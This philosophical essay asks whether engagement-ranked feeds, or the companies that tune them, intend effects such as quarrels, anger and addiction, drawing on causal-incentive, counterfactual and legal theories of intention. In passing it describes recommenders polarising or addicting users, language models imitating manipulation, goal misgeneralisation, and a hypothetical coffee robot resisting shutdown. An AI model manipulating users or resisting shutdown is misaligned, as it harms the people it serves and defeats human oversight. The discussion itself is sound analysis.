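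Klenk and Pepp's group disagree about a feed that promotes a well-argued post about the election because it will draw comments. A sound argument does not bypass anyone's reason, so the feed is not manipulating its readers by Pepp and co-authors' definition, but it may be on the indifference view. Klenk discusses a politician, originally Moti Gorin's example, who gives voters good arguments only because she thinks they will win her the election, and he thinks she still acts manipulatively. If he is right, almost any recommender tuned for engagement manipulates its users whenever it influences them, even when it recommends something excellent. Klenk sees a risk of drawing the category too broadly, though he mentions it in connection with generative AI. Pepp and co-authors' narrower definition fits the ordinary use of "manipulation" better, but applying it requires finding out how a post influences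 its readers.

### Drawing the incentive

Computer scientists have a more exact way to ask whether an objective favours influencing people. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, which are made of labelled points, called nodes, joined by arrows. A decision node stands for what the system chooses, a utility node for what it gets rewarded for, and structure nodes for everything else that matters. An arrow into a decision node means that the system has that information when it chooses. Any other arrow means that the first node directly affects the second.

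In their diagram of a feed, the user's original opinions shape a model of her opinions, which informs the decision about which posts to show. A separate node represents her influenced opinions, which depend on both the posts and her original opinions. Arrows run from the posts and the influenced opinions to clicks, the utility node. The posts can therefore raise clicks directly, by suiting her taste, or indirectly, by changing what she thinks or feels.

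The system has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if, under every best policy, the system's influence on that variable makes a difference to its expected reward. The test is to hold the system's actual choice fixed, change only the variable to what a different choice would have made it, and see whether the expected reward changes. In symbols, for every optimal policy,

E[U with X as d would have made it | what the system observes] ≠ E[U | what the system observes]

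where U is the reward, X is the variable and d is the other choice.

For example, a hypothetical feed receives a reward for each click. It can show a user a series of quarrels, which makes her angry, or a series of holiday photos, which leaves her calm.

| Posts | User's mood | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quarrels | angry | 15% |
| Quarrels | calm, as the photos would have left her | 10% |
| Photos | calm | 12% |

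The best policy is to show quarrels, which give a rate of 15%, compared with 12% for the photos. The middle row, where the user sees the same quarrels but stays calm, can't happen, but it isolates the effect of her mood. The rate there is only 10%, so quarrels are better than photos only because of their effect on her mood, and the feed therefore has an instrumental control incentive over it.

Now suppose the photos would get a click rate of only 8%. The feed would show quarrels even if they left her calm, but the incentive remains because her anger still adds five points to the click rate. Everitt and colleagues say that an earlier formal notion of intention, by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, is more refined in this respect because it includes only the variables that determine what the best policy does.

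Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive over a variable if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the utility. The feed's diagram has such a path, from posts through influenced opinions to clicks. Researchers can rule out an incentive without any data if there is no path, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is. The analysis also depends on the arrows being correct.

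Because the path must end in the reward, the definition leaves out side effects. Suppose every run of quarrels that brought a feed more clicks also made neighbours stop speaking to each other. If their silence had no effect on clicks, the feed would have no incentive to divide them, though the damage would be as regular and as bad as if it did. The damage would be a by-product, like the sound a heart makes as it pumps blood.

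The diagram also suggests that engineers could fix the problem by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, instead of for actual clicks. The system would then gain nothing by changing her opinions. Everitt and colleagues warn that the separate model must predict what the original user would click, without absorbing the effects of posts she has already read. They suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the feed offered only that post.

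*Discovering Agents* (2022) disputes that this makes the feed safe. On one plausible reading of the redesigned system, the recommender would still adapt its behaviour if its recommendations began to influence people differently, a sign that it is influencing them in a goal-directed way. This could happen, for example, if engineers trained the click model on people the feed had already influenced. The paper concludes that analysts can trust the simple diagrams only when the other parts of the system don't adapt to changes elsewhere. That condition is hard to meet for a company that keeps retraining its models on its users.

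A system has an incentive to influence users if doing so would help it meet its objective, but it may not act on that incentive. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons. The training data may be too limited, training may stop too early, the model may be too small, or it may settle on a strategy that is better than nearby alternatives but not the best. Influence may also be too difficult or slow to be worthwhile. A recommender can't get a user addicted in a single step, so a system that optimises over many steps has more opportunities to benefit from influence. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a simulation in which a learning algorithm found a strategy of polarising users early on and then catering to their polarised opinions.

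Systems can also influence people harmfully without any such incentive. Carroll and colleagues point out that a language model may learn manipulative behavior from the internet text it was trained to imitate. An analyst who looked only at the objective would miss this, because the behavior comes from the data.

### What the system actually learned

A trained model may also pursue something other than its objective. In his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward changes a system so that whatever led to the reward becomes more likely in future, but that the system does not necessarily represent reward, let alone seek it.

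Researchers call one version of this gap goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The agent had been rewarded for reaching the coin but had learned to run right, which earned the same reward during training.

A feed could do something similar. Suppose a model trained during an election learns to predict comments on any post that names a candidate. After the vote, users lose interest in these posts, but the model keeps ranking them highly until engineers retrain it. During those weeks, knowing that the feed favours posts that name candidates would be more useful for predicting what it shows than knowing that its objective is comments.

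A defender of functions can accommodate this example, because the model's habit still has the function of predicting comments even though it no longer predicts them, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood even though it pumps badly. The objective explains how the habit arose, but it is a poor guide to what the habit will do when circumstances change. Even if the purpose lies in the objective, it does not follow that the system will do whatever best serves that objective.

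### A sum of many purposes

So far we have assumed that the feed maximises a single thing, such as clicks or watch time. But a real value model adds up many terms, some with negative weights, and it is hard to say what the purpose of such a sum would be.

In the earlier example with a comment weight of 15, post B, the quarrel, scored 0.95, of which 0.90 came from comments. A post C, a birth announcement with a 0.50 chance of a like and a 0.03 chance of a comment, would also score 0.95 and rank equally with B, but more than half of its score would come from likes. If the company then adds a weight of −20 on blocks, and B has a 0.02 chance of provoking one, the block term subtracts 0.40 and B drops to 0.55, even though the comment term still adds 0.90.

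The calculation maximises the sum, but calling this the purpose of the whole is no more informative than saying that a shopper's purpose is to buy the basket she likes best. The separate terms are better candidates for having functions. Comments explain most of B's position, and the new weight may be there because it reduces blocks. The purpose of the feed as a whole is then whatever compromise the terms produce, and quite possibly nobody could have described that compromise before the tests came back.

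The automated search that tunes Instagram's weights serves several metrics rather than a single purpose, and staff negotiate when the metrics conflict. These people decide for reasons they could explain, so looking for a single purpose in the software leads back to the designers.

### The purpose of a system is what it does

Stafford Beer, a British theorist of management and cybernetics, argued much more simply that the purpose of a system is what it does. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, calls the idea that "the machine is never broken" an eye-opening insight, and recommends starting from the assumption that a system's outputs are precisely what it was designed to produce. On this view, if a feed spreads quarrels, spreading them would be part of its purpose.

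In April 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the maxim in an essay on Astral Codex Ten, "Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does". If the maxim were true, he wrote, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of New York's buses would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. The hospital is trying to cure as many patients as possible, but curing cancer is hard. In a passage quoted in *The Purpose of the System Is What it Does* (Assistant Village Idiot, 2025), he also complained that nobody uses the phrase for obvious truths, such as that airlines exist to transport people, but for claims such as that the police must exist to tolerate crime because they are bad at solving it.

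Many readers defended the maxim, and Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. The most popular defence was roughly that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, we should consider whether it is succeeding at a hidden one. Alexander agreed, but objected that the maxim presents a hidden purpose as the only possible explanation.

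He is right about the maxim as worded. The buses emit carbon dioxide, but the city does not run them because of it, and a theory of function needs that "because". The defenders' version is more useful for feeds, since it directs attention to why people leave a system as it is. Suppose engineers propose a change that would reduce quarrels, but managers reject it because a test shows that comments would fall. The comments that quarrels attract then help explain why the quarrels persist. If nobody has ever looked into the quarrels, they may be more like the leaking hose, which stays as it is without serving a purpose. Beer's maxim does not distinguish between these cases, because both feeds do the same thing.

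### Whether a function is an intention

A function resembles an intention in that it lets us explain a thing by its results and sets a standard that the thing can fail to meet. But Butlin treats having a function and having a goal as different ways of being subject to such standards. A heart, for example, has a function but pursues no goal. Similarly, he holds that AlexNet, a program that learned to sort images into 1,000 categories, has the function of classifying images but isn't trying to do anything.

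The weight on comments is like the heart. It may be there because it produces comments, but it does not foresee them or choose quarrels as a means to them. A manager who learns that quarrels are making users miserable can change her mind, whereas the weight stays at 15 until a person or a tuning program changes it. Calling its function an intention would suggest abilities it does not have, and would place it on a legal scale designed for people who can know what they are doing and stop.

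For some purposes, though, an investigator can study function instead of intention. To decide whether a feed's influence on people is accidental, or which weight to change to reduce it, she needs to know which effects keep the present design in place. She can learn this from test results and launch decisions without knowing what anyone intended. She would still have to ask about intention to learn whether the people who kept the design meant to cause the quarrels, accepted them or never noticed them.

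## The view that the system itself intends

The case for locating intention in the system rests on what the whole system does, since a single weight in its formula can't foresee anything. The system takes in evidence about a user, compares thousands of posts and puts the ones that score best for her first. After retraining, it may reach the same target in a new way. If such a system can have intentions, the intention behind post B, the quarrel at the top of the feed, could lie in the system even if nobody at the company shared it.

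### Predicting a thing by its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the best way to predict some things is to treat them as having beliefs, desires and goals, a strategy he called the intentional stance. Someone playing chess against a computer can't follow the millions of operations inside it, but she can expect it to take an undefended queen, because an opponent who knew the rules and wanted to win would do so. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Dennett applied the idea to people, animals, machines and hypothetical aliens.

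The claim that a feed has intentions needs a strong reading of Dennett's intentional stance. On this reading, a thing has goals in the only sense that matters if treating it as having goals predicts it well and simpler descriptions do worse. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* presents the stance more modestly, as a practical strategy that implies nothing about the real nature of the thing. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes a position in between, holding that if we accept Dennett's criterion, the usefulness of treating AI systems as agents is at least good evidence that they are agents. List's argument that firms are agents, because social science can't explain them otherwise, has much the same form.

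The comparison with simpler descriptions stops the idea from applying to everything. A stone rolls downhill as if it wanted to reach the bottom, but gravity predicts its path better. For the feed, "it wants comments" predicts that the system will keep promoting whatever people comment on. "It sorts posts by a weighted sum of predictions" predicts the same thing more exactly, without mentioning wants. Talk of goals would be useful if the system did things that the plainer description didn't lead us to expect, such as showing a dull post today because it makes a comment more likely tomorrow.

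### Definitions written for algorithms

Even if a system has goals, the intentional stance does not settle which of its many effects it intends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer a mathematical answer. They assume an agent whose beliefs are expressed as probabilities and whose preferences are expressed as numbers called utilities. Such an agent intended an action if it performed the action, had at least one alternative, and expected to do at least as well from that action as from any other. Someone having an epileptic seizure does not intend it, because she has no alternative.

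For outcomes, their basic idea is that an agent intends to affect something if it would not have acted had the act made no difference to that thing. In their example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Louis would not have planted the bomb if it could not affect Rufus, but he would have planted it even if it could not affect Sibella. He therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

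The basic idea fails if Louis wants both of them dead and either death would be reason enough to plant the bomb. He would then have planted it even if it could not affect Rufus, and even if it could not affect Sibella, which seems to show that he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of effects that together account for the act. They also discuss a doctor who removes part of a patient's lung because nothing else could cure the patient's cancer, and the patient dies. The doctor meant to affect whether the patient lived but didn't intend the death, so they also require that an intended outcome be the best one the agent thought possible.

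That addition is too strict because, as Ashton (2021) points out in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, an outcome can be good enough without being the best. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner themselves find it strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the $5 million jackpot, and suggest "hopes" instead.

Ashton took his definition from criminal law. A system directly intends a result if it had other actions available, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause the result, and aimed at it. Carroll and colleagues summarise the last condition as requiring that the result benefit the system. But Ashton also accepts an implicit aim whenever the system could foresee that an available alternative was less likely to produce the result. He argues that this reflects what courts do, since a man who fires a loaded gun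 at someone's head can hardly deny that he aimed to harm her. As worded, though, the clause covers far too much. It implies that a woman who drives to work aims to wear down her tyres, because she knows that staying at home would wear them less.

Carroll and colleagues propose a looser definition, in which a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They want to distinguish systems that reliably act on an incentive to influence people from systems that influence people by chance. They concede that researchers disagree about what it takes to understand a system as planning. They also find the other two definitions hard to apply in practice, because these can require an investigator to know the system's utilities and its model of the world. Trained systems often have no model of the world that an investigator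 can read directly.

### The garage fire

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turned the counterfactual idea into a test that researchers can run on a trained system. On their definition, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would have made that action just as good for the agent. Suppose Alice waters her plants and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends their growth.

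In their main example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose the payment is worth 100 to him, the destruction of the garage is a loss of 30, and he doesn't care about the car. Lighting the fire is then worth 70 to Bob. The table shows what not lighting it would be worth to him if one of the fire's effects happened anyway.

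| Guaranteed without Bob's fire | Value of not lighting it | As good as 70? | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No | – |
| The insurance payment | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| The garage burns down, so the insurer pays | 70 | Yes | Yes, as a means |
| Alice's car is destroyed | 0 | No | No |

The third row shows why the definition also covers means. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a robot that fetches coffee must get beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. If any of these steps were certain to happen anyway, the robot could skip it, so it intends all of them, including the resistance, which its makers may never have considered.

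Alice's car is a foreseen side effect, and so are the deaths of the passengers on the bombed aircraft. Ashton applies two counterfactual definitions of intention to the bomber, including Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, and finds that neither implies the bomber directly intended the deaths. For oblique intention he adds a probability threshold and, like the Law Commission, assumes that the agent achieves its aim. The deaths therefore count as obliquely intended even if the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. An investigator could apply this threshold without knowing how much the agent values the deaths, which would be convenient when the agent is software.

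The direct test depends on what the agent believes about the world. In a story that philosophers have discussed for decades, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he did not know the pedestrian was his uncle.

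### Comedy, drama and addictive content

Ward and colleagues also apply their definition to an imaginary recommender, adapted from an example by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. A user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and the system infers which from her past behaviour. It can show her comedy, drama or something addictive. She watches anything that matches her preference and anything addictive. The system receives a reward of 1 if she watches and 0 if she doesn't.

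Two policies, or rules for choosing what to show, always earn the full reward. One matches the user's preference and the other shows addictive content every time. A company that looked only at watch time couldn't tell them apart. But we can imagine changing the user so that addictive content no longer tempts her and she watches only what she prefers. The table adds a third policy for comparison.

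| Policy | Average reward, ordinary user | Average reward, immune user |
|---|---|---|
| Match her preference | 1 | 1 |
| Always show addictive content | 1 | 0 |
| Always show comedy | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The matching policy works equally well for both users, so a system that follows it has no reason to change, but the addictive policy stops working. If a system that follows the addictive policy then switches to matching her preference, it was showing addictive content because of her weakness for it. If it keeps showing her addictive content after it has had time to adapt, watch time is no longer a reason for doing so, even if watch time explains how the system learned to do it.

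A system that follows the addictive policy intends the user to watch, because if she were certain to watch anyway, any other policy would be just as good. A system that matches her preference intends the same result for the same reason, so anyone who objects only to the addictive system must be objecting to its means. The example has no variable for the means, because "addictive" describes the content rather than anything that happens to the user. We could add a variable for a craving that addictive content produces and that makes her watch. If she were certain to have the craving anyway, the system could show her anything and she would still watch, so by the reasoning about the coffee robot, the system would intend the craving too.

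The result depends on which alternatives we compare. Always showing comedy earns the reward only half the time, so watch time is a good reason to prefer addictive content to comedy, but not to matching her taste, which is already just as good without guaranteeing anything. A system that ends up with the addictive policy rather than the taste-matching one may do so by an accident of its training. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the alternatives in this way. They imagine a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends both results. Compared with another job that pays the same but would please his parents instead, he intends only to impress her.

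### Several reasons, and chance

Ward and colleagues refine the definition in two ways. Agents often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax, but would keep the money if giving it away brought only one of these benefits. If she were guaranteed the tax saving even when she kept the money, she would still prefer to give, so the simple definition wrongly implies that she did not intend the saving. The refined definition therefore allows a set of outcomes, provided that no smaller set would be enough. Alice also gets the charity's newsletter, but the definition excludes it because the other outcomes are enough without it.

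Chance is the other complication. Suppose the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, and the system counts this as watching. She would have "watched" whatever it showed her, so the system did not intend it on those nights. The refined definition therefore also picks out the circumstances in which the system made a difference. In symbols, an agent with policy π intends a set of outcomes if there is another policy π′ for which

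E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with those outcomes fixed as π would have made them]

where E[U] is the expected reward and we fix the outcomes only in the relevant circumstances. No smaller set of outcomes or circumstances may satisfy the inequality.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition gives the opposite of the right answer for the sleeping user. It requires an intended outcome to be the best possible one, so if the system does best when she falls asleep, it intends her to watch only on the nights when she is asleep. Ward and colleagues prove that, on their own definition, an agent can't intend an outcome it believes it can't influence.

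### Intention and incentive

They also prove that intention is connected to instrumental control incentives, which a system has over anything it would benefit from influencing. In a causal diagram, an intention and an incentive both require a path of arrows from the system's decision through the outcome to its reward. A diagram can therefore rule out an intention but can't establish one.

However, a system can have an incentive to cause an effect without intending it. In the earlier example, the user clicked on 15% of quarrels partly because they made her angry, so the feed had an incentive to affect her mood. We can test for this incentive by considering how often she would click on the same quarrels in a different mood. To test for intention, we also need to know how often she would click on photos if she were already angry, because this test changes the posts while keeping her mood fixed.

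If the answer is 16%, the feed could drop the quarrels once her anger was guaranteed, so it shows them in order to make her angry. If the answer is 13%, the quarrels would still be the better choice even with her anger guaranteed. By the simple version of the test, her anger then benefits the feed but isn't why it shows her quarrels.

### Inferring intentions from behaviour

The definition so far depends on what the system believes and values, but Ward and colleagues add a version that depends only on its behaviour. Investigators guarantee an outcome, whatever the system does, and observe whether its behaviour changes. If it does, the system intended that outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree for a system that responds optimally to every possible change in its surroundings and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. No real system is likely to respond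 that well, so in practice the result is approximate.

They first apply the behavioural version to CoinRun. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of an agent that had learned to run right, it still ran to the end of the level, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course, so it did intend to get the coin. Both agents had earned their reward by reaching coins, so an observer could not have told from the objective alone which one intended to get the coin.

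They then tried GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, it told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. Once the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. According to the test, it had intended the user to get medical help. In another demonstration, they instructed it to make the user say "banana". It gave hints about a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana first, and carried on when the user mentioned an apple. The second demonstration is more convincing because the researchers had set the goal and could check that the test identified it.

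In another demonstration, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, this result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, just as Louis failed to recognise his uncle. Or it may have recognised them all along, and the word "C-4" led it to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. The test result fits both explanations, because the sentence that guaranteed the outcome also gave GPT-4 new information.

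### Thermostats

Ward and colleagues concede that the behavioural version applies to "a very broad range of systems". It seems to apply to a thermostat, which warms a room by turning on the heating. If the sun were certain to warm the room anyway, the thermostat would leave the heating off, so by this test it intends to warm the room.

They reply that the test is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent. A thermostat responds sensibly to very few changes. For example, a candle under its sensor will keep the heating off even when the room is freezing. But this reply isn't enough by itself, because we could describe a smaller world containing only the sensor and the heating, where the thermostat would respond perfectly to any change.

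Dennett's comparison handles the thermostat better. "It turns on the heating below 19 degrees" predicts everything a thermostat does, and adding that it wants the room to be warm predicts nothing more. The two ideas work best together because the counterfactual test identifies which outcomes a system would be pursuing if it were pursuing any, and the comparison with simpler descriptions helps us decide whether it is.

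### Commitment and understanding

Other critics say that these definitions leave out what makes something an intention. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions are commitments. Someone who intends to visit her sister on Saturday doesn't keep reconsidering the visit, and she turns down plans that would conflict with it. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention as "choice with commitment", and adds that an agent with an intention has to work out how to carry it out.

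Ward and colleagues reply that their definition concerns the choice of a whole policy, which already settles what the system will do later. Ashton similarly suggests that an algorithm whose policy no longer changes is arguably committed to acting in a particular way. But a thermostat is committed in that sense too. Bratman's planner could change her mind about Saturday and has a reason not to keep changing it, whereas a system with a fixed policy has nothing to reconsider. Ward and colleagues do distinguish the intention with which an agent acts from an intention for the future, and Bratman's objection is much stronger against the claim that a system has intentions for the future.

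A more sweeping objection is that machines understand nothing. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that people instinctively attribute minds to anything that can converse with them, and that language models contain no beliefs. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses the related challenge of explaining how a system whose only input is text could understand anything about the outside world. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), by contrast, concludes that on a wide range of theories of belief and desire, agents built on language models can have both. If having a belief just means being disposed to act and think in certain ways, a machine could have one. But the paper allows that these agents may not qualify under a theory that requires something like human psychology inside the machine.

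A feed doesn't converse, so people are unlikely to credit it with a mind because it talks like a person. Some of the arguments for crediting language agents with minds don't apply to it either. One relies on these agents storing sentences designed to work like beliefs and plans, and a value model stores nothing of the kind.

A lack of understanding also complicates the formal definitions, because their results depend on which variables we use. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If being hit and dying are separate variables, whoever diverts the trolley intends the man to be hit but not to die. If they are a single variable, that person intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate for someone who can't imagine the man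 being hit and surviving.

Similarly, an observer could draw a diagram in which post B's rise leads to a quarrel and the quarrel leads to comments. The test might show that the feed intends the quarrel as a means. But if the system represents only the chance of a comment and not the quarrel, the case would be like Louis running over a stranger, and the intention to cause a quarrel would exist only in the observer's diagram. Ward and colleagues recognise the general problem, since their test assumes that the observer's causal model matches the system's.

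### Measuring goals in trained systems

Some researchers have recently looked inside the system as well as at its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, to reach a goal square on a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

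Although Arghal and colleagues didn't design it for this purpose, the comparison is close to a counterfactual test. Removing the door guarantees the result the key was for, and the model then usually left the key alone. This suggests it had mostly been fetching the key to get through. The remaining 17% looks more like a habit of picking up keys. A yes-or-no definition can't describe that mixture well.

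They also trained small programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's moves broadly fitted this map. Similar evidence would help with the quarrel case, because a probe might show whether a ranking model represents quarrels at all. But finding information inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it.

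Behaviour alone can mislead because a system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, not the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore uses smaller tasks to estimate what a model can do, then measures how far it uses those abilities in a larger one. Another option is to ask the system. *Technical Report* (2025), on goal drift, compares what language-model agents say their goals are with what they do. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that language models readily contradict themselves, and that if a model takes no actions, it is unclear which statement shows what it really believes. We can guess that an animal wants food or safety, but researchers still disagree about whether language models have any drives at all.

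Other proposals replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, defines an "intention quotient" between 0 and 1 that measures how close an agent's policy comes to achieving or avoiding a goal. A high score is evidence of an intention but does not prove it. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose rating systems from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, then averaging the ratings. They describe the test as a proposal that is not yet validated. The average can also hide a low rating. A system rated 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else averages 3.2, which puts it in a band they describe as "foresightful". They suggest using the separate ratings to choose safeguards, and these also seem much more useful than the average for judging intention.

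### What this leaves for the designers

Carroll and colleagues say that in speaking of a system's intent they are making no claim about its mind or moral status. They also say they are "emphatically *not* absolving designers" of their responsibility to build safe systems, so they reject any attempt by a company to blame its feed on the grounds that the feed has intentions of its own.

They are right that the one doesn't follow from the other. When a man hires an assassin, both intend the victim's death, and neither intention lessens the other. Likewise, a company could intend more comments while its system intends quarrels as the means of getting them. Ashton thinks that a definition of intention for algorithms could even make it harder for owners to claim they didn't know what their algorithm was doing.

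*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies the counterfactual test to a system's design rather than to the system itself. It treats an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture, which seems to trace the intention back to the people who chose that architecture. Chiappetta and Mahari connect the system and its design more directly. How much a system behaves as though it had intentions depends on how much it remembers, how far ahead it plans and what it can do without asking, and developers decide all of these. Engineers who extend a feed's planning from the next click to the next month may be giving it the capacity to intend a user's craving, even if they don't intend the craving themselves.

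## Whether choosing a metric means intending its effects

A company that gives comments more weight in its feed's ranking intends to get more comments. Many of those comments may come from quarrels, and the view that designers intend what their system does depends on whether the company intends the quarrels too. A feed's designers intend nearly all of its results if choosing a metric means intending all its effects, but hardly any of the results people complain about if they intend only to raise the metric.

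### Measured results, means and by-products

A result can be what a metric counts. An angry reply is a comment, so it adds to the score of a feed tuned for comments. A result can also be a means by which the metric rises. If a post angers a reader into writing a reply she wouldn't otherwise have written, the metric doesn't count her anger, but the total would be lower without it. Or the result may be a by-product that brings the company nothing, such as neighbours falling out and no longer speaking.

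Whether a team intends the angry replies its metric rewards is harder to decide than it looks. The team may count comments because it takes them as a sign of friendly conversation, in which case a hostile reply counts toward the metric without serving the team's aim. Most of the dispute is about the anger, which a company can sincerely dislike even while depending on it.

We could ask the designers whether they would still want this ranking if comments rose just as much without quarrels. Almost any manager would sincerely say yes, but this shows only that they don't value quarrels for their own sake. A patient who books a tooth extraction would also prefer relief without it, yet she still intends the extraction. To find out whether quarrels are a means, we have to ask instead whether the designers would still want the heavy weight on comments if the quarrels were going to happen anyway.

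Suppose a heavier weight brings a small feed 300 extra comments a day, and the company values the viewing time it loses at 150 comments. If 250 of the extra comments come from quarrels, a company that was sure of getting those quarrels anyway would leave the weight alone, because changing it would add only 50 comments. The quarrels are therefore its reason for the change. If only 50 come from quarrels, the change would still be worth making for the other 250, so the quarrels help a little but aren't why the company acts.

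A team could get that breakdown by sorting the comments from an A/B test. But intention depends on what the designers believe, so a team that has never looked at the breakdown doesn't intend the quarrels as a means, even if they produce nearly all of its extra comments.

### Comments and the quarrels made of them

The doctrine of double effect treats harm as a means more severely than harm as a side effect, so defendants have a motive to describe their means narrowly. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Philippa Foot (1967) imagined cavers trapped by rising water behind a fat man who is stuck in the only exit. They have a stick of dynamite. Foot thought that defenders of the doctrine would rightly reject the excuse that the cavers intend only to blow him into small pieces and merely foresee his death, but would have considerable difficulty explaining where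 to draw the line. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Jonathan Bennett made the problem harder by pointing out that even a pilot who bombs civilians to demoralise their government strictly needs them only to seem dead until the war is over.

A company could similarly say that it intended the comments but not the quarrels. That sounds as bad as the cavers' excuse, because a quarrel like the one under post B consists of comments. But comments needn't form a quarrel, since a birth announcement attracts them too. If a team wants more comments of any kind, congratulations would serve its aim equally well. The excuse no longer works once the team has found that the busiest threads are quarrels and decided to get more threads like those.

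William FitzPatrick's solution to the problem of closeness is roughly that a harm is too close to count as a side effect if what the agent intends constitutes the harm, as blowing a man to pieces constitutes killing him. Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences*, avoids the problem by asking whether the agent means to involve the victims in something in order to benefit from their involvement. The bomber may not strictly need the civilians dead, but he means to involve them in his explosions.

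Quinn's version fits a feed uncomfortably well. Whether or not the company intends a user's anger, it intends to draw her into a thread to get her replies. It also intends to draw her into threads where people are congratulating someone. The complaint therefore applies only where taking part is bad for her, which depends on her and the thread rather than on the company's intention.

### Side effects that are certain

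For serious crimes, English law makes much of this unnecessary because it can treat a virtually certain side effect as intended. The main reason, which Ashton gives, is that without such a rule, anyone accused of a crime could claim to have been pursuing something else and to have caused the harm along the way. The argument is at least as strong for companies, because almost every metric sounds innocent when described on its own, and a platform can cause quarrels without listing them as a target.

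The label varies between legal systems. Under the American Model Penal Code, someone aware that a result is "practically certain" acts knowingly, and knowledge is a separate level of culpability just below purpose. An English lawyer and an American one could therefore agree on every fact about a launch but disagree about whether to call the quarrels intended.

On the Law Commission's proposal, whether a team intends an effect depends on what it expects to happen if its plan succeeds. The team therefore can't deny intending the effect on the grounds that its launch might have failed, just as the aircraft bomber can't deny intending the deaths on the grounds that his bomb might have been a dud.

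If every certain side effect counts as intended, people intend a great many things. Ashton notes that under his own definition, the aircraft bomber obliquely intends not to go shopping. Any ranking, even one by date, is virtually certain to deprive some authors of readers. A company can't avoid the problem by declining to choose a metric. Stray and colleagues point out that a rule against promoting false news doesn't determine which news a recommender should select, so designers still have to give it an objective. The certainty of a side effect seems to matter morally only when the effect is a serious harm that the aim doesn't justify.

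### Facebook's points for interaction

Facebook's January 2018 change is probably the best-documented case of a company choosing a metric and then learning its effects. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the change using internal documents. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that product managers' goal would change from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research that passively consuming media, notably video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He also said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

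Facebook was also responding, less publicly, to a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017. People were writing fewer posts of their own, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. In a training video, one employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

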